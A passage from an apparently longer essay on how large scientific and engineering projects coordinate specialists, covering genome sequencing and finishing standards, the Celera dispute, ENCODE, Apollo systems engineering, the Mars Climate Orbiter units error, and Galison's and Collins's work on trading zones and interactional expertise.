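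Real clones came out worse. Some DNA does not survive well in bacteria, so the reads are not a random sample and more of them may not help. Repeated sequences cause a different problem. If a stretch R, 6,000 bases long, occurs three times in a clone whose true order is A R B R C R D, the order A R C R B R D would produce the same 500-base reads, because no read reaches from one side of R to the other. Even eighty-fold coverage would leave the two orders equally likely. The software may also merge the reads from all three copies into one and join A directly to D.

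A simple program can catch some of these mistakes. If the assembly merges three copies of a sequence into one, that stretch shows 24-fold coverage instead of eightfold. If the centre reads both ends of a 10,000-base fragment, one end may fall in A and the other in B, which shows what follows A. Other cases needed a finisher who could look at the assembly, guess what had gone wrong and try one laboratory method after another. The draft of 2000 covered about 90% of the part of the genome the project aimed to sequence and had about 150,000 gaps. The finished sequence covered about 99% and had 341 gaps, and finishing it took about as much time and money as the entire draft.

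### What "finished" meant

Centres could work separately only if they agreed on what they would hand over. In 1997 the project's leaders set a standard for finished sequence of fewer than one error in 10,000 bases, with no gaps. A program called Phred helped them apply it. From the machine's signal, Phred estimated the probability *P* that a base was wrong, and gave the base a score

*Q* = −10 log₁₀ *P*

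A score of 20 means one chance in 100 of an error, and a score of 40 means one in 10,000, which was the project's standard. If two reads with scores of 20 agree, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is also about one in 10,000. A technician could therefore tell whether a sequence was probably good enough without knowing the right answer.

Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues, in *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, tested how well this had worked. They made new reads from 197 finished clones supplied by seven centres and compared the resulting sequences with the ones the centres had submitted. Every centre met the accuracy standard. In 184 of the clones, fewer than one base in 10,000 was wrong, and 59 had no errors.

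But 12 clones contained an error affecting at least 50 consecutive bases. Some finishers had joined the wrong pieces in a repetitive region, and others had relied on a fragment that had lost part of its DNA. In most of these cases, the centre's own data already showed signs of a problem. Smaller errors sometimes came from a mutated fragment. Quality scores do little to catch these errors, because a machine can read a mutated copy perfectly.

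The strongest predictor of quality was which centre had done the work. The best centre made about one error per 154,000 bases, and the worst made about one per 25,000. Schmutz and colleagues attributed the differences partly to the centres' different thresholds for calling a region finished. How strictly a group checked for gaps depended on production pressure, the difficulty of the region, the staff's experience and how closely the group kept in touch with the rest of the project. The written standard therefore guaranteed a minimum, but quality above that minimum still depended on people's judgement.

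Centres also checked one another's work. The Sanger Centre, a large British sequencing laboratory, exchanged 38 finished clones with a Californian group, and each reassembled the other's raw data. They found about one wrong base in 651,000. Reassembling existing data is cheaper than making new reads, but Schmutz and colleagues warn that it misses some of the errors new reads would expose.

### Publishing every night

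*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the human genome project's best-known rule, on the rapid release of data, to biologists who studied a nematode worm. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had led the sequencing of the worm, were used to sharing unfinished data. In February 1996, at a meeting of about 50 scientists and administrators in Bermuda, they proposed that the human project do the same. The participants agreed that large centres should automatically put any assembly longer than 1,000 bases online, preferably every day, and send finished sequence to the public databases at once.

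The rule was meant to let centres see what the others had done, avoid sequencing the same region twice and notice poor work early. It was also meant to make the sequence harder to patent. Waterston later recalled that if data "wasn't out there, it didn't count". A shared website also listed the regions each centre intended to sequence.

Some experienced people thought daily release was unwise. One delegate disliked the idea of "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, boycotted the meeting. He favoured open data but said a supervisor needed more than 24 hours to find out whether the machine was running properly and the technician knew what to do. Sulston answered that the nightly data was a prerelease, which people could ignore. In practice the rule was looser than it sounds. A month before the meeting, the Sanger Centre itself was releasing data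 weekly.

Olson had a point, since putting a bad assembly online does not correct it. But daily release let people in other laboratories see it, and they might recognise the mistake, much as a more experienced sailor on Hutchins's ship might catch an error in a bearing passed on by a less experienced one. The laboratories adopted these rules partly under pressure from funders. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* records that some groups feared their institutions or governments would not accept the rules. But the American National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, and groups that wanted to stay in the project had to follow them.

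### From ninety laboratories to a few

European yeast biologists had divided their work much more finely. *Uncorking wine yeast genomics from grape to glass* reports that their project coordinated more than 600 researchers in over 90 laboratories for about eight years. They published the first complete sequence of any chromosome in 1992 and completed the yeast genome, 12 million bases on 16 chromosomes, in 1996. The genome averaged about 130,000 bases per laboratory, less than the length of a single clone of human DNA.

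So small laboratories could produce a coherent genome if someone coordinated them, but they were slower to share their sequences. Some reached the network's database later than worm biologists would have liked, perhaps because laboratories were protecting their credit or priority in journals.

The human project's twenty centres averaged about 140 million bases each, a thousand times the average in the yeast project, and nine of them produced about 94% of the sequence. Many experts had argued that sequencing on this scale needed fewer groups, to streamline the work and keep expertise together. A centre with a whole chromosome can resolve a mismatch between two neighbouring clones itself. The comparison with yeast cannot show that concentration was better in itself, because the human genome is about 250 times as long and the machines had improved.

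Sequencing centres later became nearly interchangeable for ordinary sequencing. In *A Distributed Whole Genome Sequencing Benchmark Study*, centres in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver sequenced the same human cell lines. When researchers analysed the data with the same software, results varied about as little between centres as between repeat runs at one centre.

### The job nobody had assigned

In 1999 Eric Lander, who led one of the large American centres, asked David Haussler, a computer scientist at Santa Cruz, to help find genes in the draft sequence. Haussler recruited a graduate student, Jim Kent, who had written software for the games industry. But the draft was still in small pieces, and the two teams assigned to assemble it were not succeeding. Kent decided to try assembling it himself, although Haussler's group had no funding or instructions to do so.

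Haussler described how Kent assembled the genome in an interview with Gitschier (2013), *Life, the Universe, and Everything*. Kent's program had to combine 13 types of input, including the cloned fragments, the maps and RNA sequences, and many of them contradicted one another. A map might place fragment X before fragment Y, while an RNA copied from a gene that spans both puts Y first. To write a rule for such a case, a programmer has to know how maps and RNA evidence can each be wrong, and which error is more likely here. Kent worked night and day for about four weeks and delivered the assembly on 22 June 2000, four days before the White House announced the draft.

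Haussler thinks that a committee would have argued for years, that a team working on separate modules would also have taken years, and that only one person, "a genius with everything in his head", could have assembled the genome in time. Haussler is a colleague recalling a success, and nobody tested the alternative, although the failure of two teams is some evidence for his view. However, a team at the rival company Celera finished its own assembly two days after Kent. Celera's problem was easier in one respect, because most of its data came from one laboratory in one form. Kent had to reconcile data that many laboratories had produced for different purposes, and the project's standards had not removed the contradictions.

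Kent saw that the input needed for finding genes was not coming and took on a different job. A narrow component, such as a program built only to find genes, could not have started without that input. But once Kent had worked out how to weigh the evidence, a program with no understanding of genetics applied the rules to the entire genome. In places it merged neighbouring clones wrongly, which left false duplications in the draft that finishers later removed.

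### The quarrel with Celera

Celera did without the maps and the clones. Its whole-genome shotgun method broke up all the DNA at once and left a computer to assemble the reads. When James Weber and Gene Myers proposed this method for the human genome, *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* replied that clones let groups try different methods independently without duplicating each other's work. Clones also limit the errors that repeats cause, because a copy of R on another chromosome can disrupt the assembly of a whole genome but not of a single clone.

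*The sequence of the human genome* (2001), Celera's paper, describes about 27 million reads, made in nine months, that covered the genome 5.11 times. By the formula above, those reads alone would have missed about 0.6% of the bases, or nearly 18 million. Celera therefore added public data, which the Bermuda rules had made available to everyone. It cut the public sequence into 550-base segments, which added 2.9-fold coverage and brought the total to about eightfold in the regions the public project had sequenced.

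*Shotgun strategies* (2002) reports that Waterston, Lander and Sulston questioned whether Celera had produced its sequence by the shotgun method. If the public project's sequence is cut into segments at even intervals, then at 2.9-fold coverage a new segment starts every 190 bases and shares 360 with the one before. A program can often put such segments back in their original order, which recovers the public project's assembly as well as its data. If that happened, any agreement between the two drafts would be poor evidence that either was right. By contrast, ATLAS and CMS could confirm each other's result because they had built separate detectors.

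An accuracy score for each base could not settle this dispute, which was about where the order of the pieces came from. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* later examined an assembly of Celera's own reads. Celera had read both ends of its fragments, and the paired fragments covered the genome 39 times, which helped the software bridge repeats. The order and direction of the pieces matched the nearly complete public sequence for about 97% of the assembly. The method therefore worked better than its critics had predicted, though researchers needed the clone-based public sequence to confirm this.

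Whole-genome shotgun became the usual method, but it still needed skilled checking. As late as 2007, Schatz, Phillippy and colleagues wrote in *Hawkeye* that sequencing was highly automated but that assembly and finishing required "painstaking manual curation". They built a program that displayed an assembly so that a person could spot the errors.

### Agreeing on the data but not on the word

Annotators had no test as simple as checking whether two reads overlap. From its draft, the public project estimated that humans have about 31,000 protein-coding genes. By 2004 it had lowered the estimate to between 20,000 and 25,000, mainly because programs had counted scattered fragments of one gene as several genes. *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, a history of the main yeast database, points out that such mistakes can spread because poor information in one database corrupts others. Format checks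 don't catch these mistakes if the wrong label is in the correct format.

A much larger disagreement followed from ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, which set out to catalogue the working parts of the human genome. More than 400 researchers used common procedures to measure, for example, where proteins attach to DNA and which stretches the cell copies into RNA. The consortium also gave a few people the job of taking an overall view. Its main paper, published in 2012, lists two coordinators for the data analysis as a whole, as well as leaders for data production and for particular analyses.

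"An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome", published by the ENCODE project in 2012, assigned a biochemical function to 80% of the genome. In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and colleagues attacked the claim, arguing that a stretch of DNA has a function only if natural selection maintains it for what it does. On most estimates, that is true of only around a tenth of the genome. Suppose a protein attaches wherever it meets a particular sequence of six bases. Chance alone produces that sequence about once every 4⁶, or 4,096, bases, which is some 750,000 times in the genome. An experiment could correctly find the protein at many of those places even if hardly any of them matter to the organism.

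Both sides could accept every measurement and still disagree about what counted as "functional", because ENCODE's procedures standardized what laboratories meant by a binding site but didn't settle what biologists meant by that word. In 2014 several ENCODE scientists wrote that biochemical, genetic and evolutionary evidence pick out different parts of the genome, and that researchers need all three. The coordinators had understood the data very well. Someone also had to ask whether the headline number meant what readers would take it to mean, and the most forceful objections came from outside the consortium.

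### Completing the sequence, then repeating it

The 341 gaps lasted for years. In 2004 the project's scientists said that more of the same work would not close them. They suggested using much longer reads and DNA from a hydatidiform mole, a failed pregnancy whose cells usually carry two identical copies of the father's chromosomes. In ordinary cells, two nearly identical stretches of DNA may come from different places in the genome, or they may be the mother's and father's versions of the same place. A mole with identical copies rules out the second possibility, so any difference between the stretches means they come from different places.

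The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium used both ideas. In 2022 it published the first complete sequence of a human genome, apart from the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023. The 2022 sequence added nearly 200 million bases. Reads of about 20,000 bases easily crossed repeats like R. Around the middle of a chromosome, where short sequences repeat for millions of bases, the consortium had to rely on rare differences between the copies and on longer, less accurate reads. Its members fitted the two kinds of read together partly by hand. Adam Phillippy, who helped lead the consortium, had also helped write the 2007 program for inspecting assemblies.

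A year later some of the same people released Verkko, a program that automated the procedure. On one person's DNA it assembled 20 of the 46 chromosomes without gaps. As with Kent's work, someone who understood several kinds of evidence solved the problem once, and software then took over most of it. Software took over fastest where results could be checked without knowing what the DNA meant, for example by testing whether paired reads landed the right distance apart.

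Later projects depend on that. A pangenome is a reference built from many people's genomes, so that researchers do not have to compare everyone with a single sequence. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium published a first draft from 47 people in 2023 and released data from more than 200 in 2025. The Earth BioGenome Project, which aims to eventually sequence every known species of animal, plant, fungus and other complex organism, set a target in 2025 of sequencing 150,000 species in four years. No team could sequence that many, over 3,000 a month, with the methods of 2003. The project's accuracy standard is still fewer than one error in 10,000 bases.

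Specialized machines and software now do the reading, the scoring and most of the assembly. People still decide whose genomes a pangenome should include, and curators still correct chromosomes that the software has joined wrongly. Somebody also has to identify the sample. If a collector mistakes one beetle species for another, the machines will produce an accurate genome under the wrong name. A program can catch the mistake by comparing a short stretch of the DNA with a library of sequences from known species, but many of the species due to be sequenced are not in any library, and a taxonomist who knows the group has to identify those.

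## Who holds a large engineering programme together?

Firing a rocket engine shakes every part of the rocket, whereas reading one stretch of a genome doesn't alter the next. In *The Secret of Apollo*, the historian and engineer Johnson describes how vibration broke structural joints and electrical connections on early missiles. No structural, electrical or propulsion engineer could solve this alone. Systems engineering developed around such problems. Systems engineers work out what the whole machine has to do, divide the work among specialists, and make sure their parts work together.

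### From missiles to the Moon

Before the Second World War, separate branches of the US Army developed aircraft, guns and radios, and staff at Wright Field in Ohio fitted them together afterwards. That was good enough for a bomber with machine guns at open windows, but not for an intercontinental missile, whose parts depended on one another from the start. In 1954 the air force put General Bernard Schriever in charge of its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas. Schriever doubted that Convair, the aircraft company already developing the Atlas, could design all of it, so he hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, for the systems engineering. The air force barred the firm from making hardware for any long-range missile on which it did the systems engineering.

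Its engineers, working with outside scientists, soon found that a blunt nose cone would weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. A lighter nose cone needs a smaller rocket, so the Atlas design shrank from 460,000 pounds to 240,000, and from five engines to three. Each pound removed from the nose cone took about 63 pounds off the missile. A nose-cone specialist given a target of 7,000 pounds might have stopped once the design met it.

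Missiles still failed far too often. Engineers responded with stricter inspections, tests of complete systems and formal control of changes, and managers added controls on cost and schedule. Johnson calls this combination systems management. Samuel Phillips, an air force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, brought it to Apollo. There he set up what American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* calls an "omnipotent program office". Apollo's modular layout let NASA's centres work separately on many problems, but American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes* explains that the programme still needed central technical management.

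So claim (b), that no one directs the whole, is false of Apollo. Claim (a), that no one knows the whole, is also slightly weaker for Apollo than for CERN. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, recalls in American Spacecraft's *The Spaceships* that the two spacecraft were unfamiliar to him in April 1967, and that 27 months later he had "come to know and understand" both. He presumably didn't mean that he knew every part, and another centre was responsible for the Saturn rocket that launched them.

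Some of the integration in Apollo happened outside the organization chart. In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), a discussion among former Apollo managers, Owen Morris recalls that communication and coordination among tens of thousands of people was probably the biggest challenge. Bill Tindall was deputy to a division chief who "didn't really need a deputy", so his director lent him to other offices. He worked on the spacecraft's software and then on how to fly the mission, and his memos on the details became known as Tindallgrams.

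### What a rule can do

The Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA launched in December 1998, shows what systems engineers have to connect. It used spinning wheels to control the direction it faced. Sunlight pressed on a solar panel that stuck out on one side and slowly twisted the craft, and the wheels changed speed to absorb the twist. Before the wheels reached their limit, small thrusters fired to let them return to a normal speed. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course, which the navigators had to allow for.

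A project takes a subsystem like this through roughly seven steps. A narrow component could do part of each step by following rules, but the rest requires judgement about the whole spacecraft.

| Step | What a narrow component could do | What takes judgement about the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Check that every requirement on the thrusters traces back to one on the mission | Decide how accurately the navigators must know each push |
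| Mass and power budgets | Add up kilograms and watts and flag an excess | Decide which part of the spacecraft should give something up |
| Interface control documents | Check a file against the agreed format and units | Decide what the navigators need to know about a firing |
| Change board | Block any change that nobody has approved | Foresee how a change to the thrusters will affect navigation |
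| Design reviews | Check who attended and which questions remain open | Ask about a danger that nobody has listed |
| Integration tests | Run the procedure and compare readings with limits | Work out what an unexpected reading means |
| Verification | Match each requirement to a test result | Decide whether the test was enough like the flight |

The Mars Climate Orbiter weighed 629 kilograms at launch. Suppose its reaction wheels, thrusters and their propellant are allowed 50 kilograms, and the latest design comes to 52. A spreadsheet can flag the excess, but choosing how to remove it requires knowing how each option would affect the rest of the mission. The engineers could take two kilograms from an instrument, or save propellant by turning the craft over once a day so that the twist from sunlight cancels out. The orbiter's engineers did plan a daily flip, but dropped it when later studies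 found it unnecessary. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), nobody told the navigators, who then faced 10 to 14 times as many thruster firings as they had expected.

Good designers try to keep interfaces small enough for somebody to understand. About 100 wires joined the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft, few enough, Low writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?*, that one person could understand the whole interface and cope with the effects of a change on either side. Low guessed that ten times as many wires would have needed a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. The number of pairs of wires that might affect each other also grows about a hundredfold, from 4,950 with 100 wires to 499,500 with 1,000. According to NASA, only 36 wires joined the lunar module to the command and service module.

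Apollo's main change board for the spacecraft met 90 times in the two years before the first landing, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. Its members included the heads of the main technical groups and together represented the engineers, flight crews, doctors and scientists. They examined a piece of plastic for an astronaut's ballpoint pen in as much technical detail as the new hatch that followed the fatal fire of 1967. Low assumed that any change, however simple, might have effects well beyond those in the first analysis. A computer could have enforced the rule that nothing changes without approval, but the board's members were needed to find those effects.

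Tests found many faults without anyone needing to understand the whole spacecraft. Of the Apollo components that were otherwise ready to install, about 5% failed when shaken and about 10% failed when heated and cooled. But engineers had to think harder about an alarm on Apollo 10, when the temperature of a fuel cell, which supplied electricity, began to swing up and down in lunar orbit. The swings did no harm, but until engineers knew the cause, they could not be sure that later swings would stay as small. Within weeks they showed that a small disturbance could set off the swings when the electrical load was high and the cell fairly cool, and that the swings would always stay within limits. They then wrote a procedure for stopping them.

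### Pounds and newtons

Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the Mars Climate Orbiter and operated it from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. After each thruster firing, a program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote the values in pound-force seconds, and the navigators' software read them as newton-seconds.

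One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds went into the file as 1. That push changes the speed of a 629-kilogram craft by 7.1 millimetres per second (impulse divided by mass), but the navigators' software would have calculated 1.6. If nobody corrected the difference, the craft would be 47 kilometres from its calculated position after 100 days, ignoring gravity.

The navigators aimed for the craft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on 23 September 1999. It could probably have survived a pass at 80 kilometres, but later calculations put the actual height at 57 kilometres. It either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into an orbit around the Sun.

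The specification was correct, but NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) reports that neither the programmers nor the testers used it properly. The investigation board found no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end, and the project had not identified it as critical to the mission. The wrong units were hard to see because a 1 in the file looks the same in either system. People noticed errors in the file's format, which took four months to fix. During that time the navigators estimated the pushes themselves, using e-mails from the contractor about when the thrusters fired.

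The navigators started using the corrected files in April 1999, and within about a week they could see that something was wrong with the figures for the thrusters. Finding the cause was harder because they measured the craft's speed by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. If a push points 80 degrees away from the line to Earth, the Doppler shift shows only about 17% of it.

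The spacecraft provided a better clue. It calculated the same speed changes in the right units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. They had joined the project shortly before launch, after the main design reviews, and assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier one with symmetrical solar panels. If they had compared the two sets of figures, they would have found a ratio of about 4.45, which points straight to a confusion between pounds and newtons.

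They discussed the discrepancies by e-mail instead of filing a formal incident report, and some of the staff did not recognise the purpose of the formal procedure. Their project was flying three missions at once, and the team leader and one navigator handled the orbiter. The board's second report (NASA, 2000) adds that the project had no mission systems engineer during the flight to connect the spacecraft with the people on the ground. When the board asked who the mission manager was, people hesitated.

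In the last week, the estimated height fell from 226 kilometres to between 150 and 170. An hour before arrival, it fell to as low as 110. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the craft, but nobody had prepared or tested one, and the commands already on board left no time for it. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The wrong units were discovered two days later.

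The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories* blames managers more than the board does. It claims they would not respond to the navigators' concerns until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". The board mainly describes a failure to communicate. If the board is right, an engineer who knew both the thrusters and the navigation might have saved the craft. If the managers demanded proof, the project also needed a rule that serious doubt about the course was reason enough to act.

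The loss is a problem for both sides of the argument about general minds. A very simple program could have caught the error by comparing the file with the spacecraft's own figures, but somebody first had to realise that the file could destroy the mission. Intelligent people had the anomaly in front of them for five months, but their intelligence was not enough without the right knowledge, time and a way to make others listen.

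### Engineers with a good reputation

NASA has tried to find out what makes a good systems engineer. For *Behavioral Competencies of Highly Regarded Systems Engineers at JPL*, Derro (2005) interviewed, observed and shadowed nine engineers nominated by senior leaders, and gave them a personality test. Other NASA centres ran similar studies, which followed five engineers at the Kennedy Space Center (Lumpkin 2009, *NASA Systems Engineering Behavior Study*) and four at the Marshall Space Flight Center (Turner and Opengart 2008, *Valuable Systems Engineering Traits and Behaviors at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center*).

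Lumpkin sorted what they had in common into five themes: leadership, attitudes, communication, problem solving with systems thinking, and technical skill. Wilcox (2018), in *7 Habits of Highly Effective Engineers*, lists curiosity, self-confidence and persistence, and describes people who balance the parts while keeping the whole in view. These descriptions fit both Tindall and the engineer the orbiter project lacked.

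These accounts are weak evidence that such qualities make missions succeed. The study at NASA's Stennis Space Center (NASA, 2013) assumes that studying top performers is the best way to find what predicts superior performance. But if nine in ten admired engineers are curious, and so are nine in ten of their less admired colleagues, curiosity doesn't explain the difference, and a study of the admired ones alone can't reveal this. The Stennis researchers also had their four engineers confirm the findings about themselves, and Wilcox ranked the habits by polling viewers of a NASA webcast. *The Art and Science of Systems Engineering* (Bay, Gerstenmaier and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 390 years of combined experience, which deserves respect, but it is still the judgement of practitioners about people like themselves.

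### The case for procedure

Johnson gives most of the credit to organization. His best comparison is with the European rocket Europa, whose stages came from different countries. The British first stage flew well by itself, but every flight that combined stages failed, all but one because of problems at the interfaces. When the German and Italian teams first joined their sections, the connecting rings had different diameters. The European body in charge could not award contracts or direct the engineering, and its member states restricted access to the data it needed to fit the stages together. Its successor, the European Space Agency, borrowed heavily from NASA's methods and did much better.

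Europe had plenty of capable rocket engineers, so talent alone was not enough. But the comparison with Apollo can't separate the effect of procedures from the effects of money and authority. Apollo had a presidential deadline and more than $19 billion, and interface rules are of little use to an office without the authority to see the drawings.

Procedures also let people benefit from knowledge they do not have. The lunar probe Ranger 3 probably failed because a loose particle of metal floated between two wires and caused a short circuit. On Earth the particle would have settled at the bottom. Engineers then coated exposed pins, moved live wires apart and had spacecraft assembled in clean rooms. A technician or a machine can follow these procedures without knowing about Ranger 3.

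The board that investigated the Mars Climate Orbiter took a similar view of procedure. NASA (2000) concludes that even the best people need guidelines, that the agency already had good ones in most cases, and that most serious failures came from not following them or from a breakdown in communication. However, a talk for INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, opened with the observation that although everyone "knows" the systems-engineering process is important, it is very difficult to prove that it is effective.

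Language models can now write many of the documents that these procedures call for. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared parts of a systems-engineering document produced by several general-purpose models with a version by human experts. Text-comparison software could not tell them apart, but a close reading showed that the models had fixed some requirements too early, given numbers without support and specified more than the project needed. A format check would miss all of these faults, just as it would have passed the orbiter's file. Those models are now well out of date, so the study is poor evidence about what current ones can do. A harder test would give an AI system the orbiter's records from April 1999 and see whether it asks the spacecraft team for the team's own figures. The records would have to be disguised, because any large model's training data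 includes accounts of what happened to the orbiter.

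## How do specialists who do not share a language work together?

The Mars Climate Orbiter's programmers and navigators could have settled their mismatch with a conversion factor, because both groups were measuring the same quantity. Other specialists use one word for different things, which a conversion factor can't fix. Early in the twentieth century, for example, physicists meant different things by the mass of an electron. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought that all of it came from the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field. Albert Einstein made no assumption about its origin and started from what clocks and rulers would measure.

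The historian Thomas Kuhn concluded that people on opposite sides of such a change of theory cannot fully compare their claims. But Galison points out in *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his book *Image and Logic* (1997), that physicists did compare them. Experimenters bent beams of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields. Abraham's theory predicted that an electron at 90% of the speed of light would be 1.82 times as hard to push sideways as a slow one, while Lorentz's and Einstein's theories both predicted 2.29 times. Experimenters could tell those numbers apart using a photographic plate, whatever they thought mass was. When early results went against Lorentz, he wrote that he was at a loss, while Einstein doubted that the experiment had been done properly. Later measurements favoured 2.29, but they could not distinguish between Lorentz's and Einstein's theories, which gave the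 same number for different reasons.

### From jargon to creole

In what Galison calls a trading zone, specialists with different theories and vocabularies work out local ways to exchange results. He takes the idea from anthropology. Some peasants in a Colombian valley believed that a banknote secretly baptized in place of a child would return to its owner and bring other notes with it. The landowner's shop still accepted the note for eggs, because buyer and seller had to agree only on the price, not on what money is.

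On this account, physics has at least three subcultures: theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. Each has its own journals, meetings and standards of proof. Experimenters come to trust an effect that persists when they change the sample and temperature, and theorists a particle that their equations require. The three groups rarely change their methods at the same time, which makes physics as a whole more stable. When quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra much as before.

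Groups simplify their languages to trade with each other. Galison borrows three terms from linguistics for the stages in which a shared language develops. A jargon is a handful of shared terms for one purpose. A pidgin is a simplified language that groups use with each other but nobody speaks at home. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to grow up speaking it.

Physicists and engineers building radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War developed a shared jargon. The theorist Julian Schwinger had to predict how microwaves behave at the joints between hollow pipes, which required solving hard equations for the field at every joint. Electrical engineers often represented a complicated device, such as a loudspeaker, as a simple imaginary circuit that behaves the same way from outside. Schwinger learned to do this for the joints, and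 the engineers could then calculate with ordinary algebra. Galison insists that this was not translation, because neither side had words for these things before.

The later stages are clearer in the history of Monte Carlo simulation. After the war, physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb would ignite. They could not experiment at a hundred million degrees, and they could not solve the equations. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann proposed to let a computer play out the lives of individual particles by chance. Suppose half of all neutrons travel 3 centimetres through a material without hitting a nucleus. The computer draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and sends the neutron a distance of

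*d* = 3 log₂(1/*u*)

so that 0.25 sends it 6 centimetres and 0.8 sends it about 1. Another random number decides whether the nucleus it hits absorbs it, deflects it or splits. After thousands of neutrons, the physicists count what happened.

Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* shows that the professions that used the Monte Carlo method never agreed on what it was. Statisticians saw it as another sampling technique. The chemist Gilbert King thought it was closer to nature than any differential equation, because nature itself works by chance. Two applied mathematicians called its random element "a nuisance and a necessary evil". They also disagreed about what counted as random. Von Neumann produced his numbers by a fixed rule (square an eight-digit number, keep the middle eight digits, and do the same to the result), so the sequence had to repeat eventually. He told a puzzled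 colleague that the numbers only had to be random for practical purposes.

Everyone did share a set of procedures. If 1,000 simulated neutrons start out and ten get through a reactor's shielding, chance typically moves that count by about three, an uncertainty of roughly 30%. A programmer can make neutrons ten times as likely to get through and count each one as a tenth. About 100 then arrive, and the uncertainty falls to 10%. A chemist and a bomb designer can both use this method without agreeing on what a simulation is. These shared procedures were the pidgin, which by the 1960s had become a creole with its own journals, theorems and experts, some of whom belonged to no other field. Galison notes in *Author's response* that neither theorists nor experimenters accepted the people who ran simulations as their own.

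This is good evidence that specialists can coordinate without a common view of the whole. It is weaker evidence about what the specialists must be like, because building a pidgin takes different abilities from using one. A user could follow the recipe for shielding, but the builders had to know what they could safely leave out. Schwinger knew both the field theory and what engineers measured, so his imaginary circuits could ignore the details of the field close to a joint, because the engineers measured currents far away from it. Von Neumann likewise moved easily between bombs, reactors and the weather.

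### The trapper's form

Groups can also cooperate by sharing an object that each uses in its own way. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer called these boundary objects in a study of the early years of a zoology museum at Berkeley. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence of how a changing environment drives evolution, its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of California's wildlife before it vanished, and trappers wanted to be paid. A labelled dead animal could serve all of them, provided the trapper kept the skull intact and wrote down where and when the animal was caught.

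The trapper did not need to know any evolutionary theory, but Grinnell had to work out which details his theory would need and which of them a trapper would reliably record, so the form on the label resembles the dishwasher's data sheet. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) also warns that people often use the term "boundary object" loosely, without checking that it explains anything.

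Their own scheme, first published in 2007, sorts trading zones by whether the groups cooperate freely and whether they end up with one culture.

| | The groups merge their cultures | The groups stay distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly voluntary | Inter-language: a new shared language, as in biochemistry | Fractionated: the groups share only an object or a way of talking |
| Mostly coerced | Subversive: one group's language displaces the other's | Enforced: one group does as it is told, like galley slaves |

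Collins and colleagues include ordinary contracts for a specified product in the enforced cell. A contractor can install a seismometer of a given sensitivity at a given place without knowing that it stands beside a gravitational-wave detector, or that physicists will use it to discard data from moments when the ground shook. Only the physicists have to understand how the parts work together, so a narrow component could do the contractor's part.

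The arrangement fails when nobody can write the specification in advance. Collins and his colleagues at Cardiff hired a firm to write software for their experiments and assumed that its programmers would adjust the program as they came to understand the research. The firm did only what the contract said and charged extra for anything else. The researchers eventually hired their own programmer, who joined the team. Collins and his colleagues are even more pessimistic about projects in which many disciplines each deliver a piece without understanding the goal. They argue that whoever coordinates such a project would need to speak the language of every discipline in it.

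### Passing as a physicist

Harry Collins, a sociologist, has spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. He had not studied physics beyond school, but one day at lunch he noticed he was talking physics with them quite fluently. A listener would have struggled to say who was the outsider, though Collins told Physics World, "They are never going to give me a job." He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to practise it. He could discuss the field but could not run its experiments or do its mathematics, as a review in American Scientist (2008) observes.

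Collins tested the claim in 2006 with a version of Turing's imitation game. One gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field answered them. One question was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every direction, which it is, unlike the older cylindrical detectors. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers without being told who wrote which. Seven could not tell which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist, as Jim Giles reported in *Nature*.

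To make the test fair to someone who could talk about physics but not do it, Collins and Evans banned mathematical questions, asked nothing personal and edited the answers to remove signs of style, as they explain in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015). The test also had only nine judges. Even if each had a one-in-four chance of spotting the physicist, all nine would fail about 7.5% of the time. The judges all read the same answers, and the only outsider tested had unusually long experience.

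We can learn more about integration from an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already shown that the team could control the noise, and that arms a hundred times as long would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which sends escaping laser light back into the instrument. It had not, though the big detector would need it. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could introduce noise that the prototype had never shown. "Of course," said Barish, but he thought that dealing with such noise was a matter of hard work and that it posed no fundamental danger.

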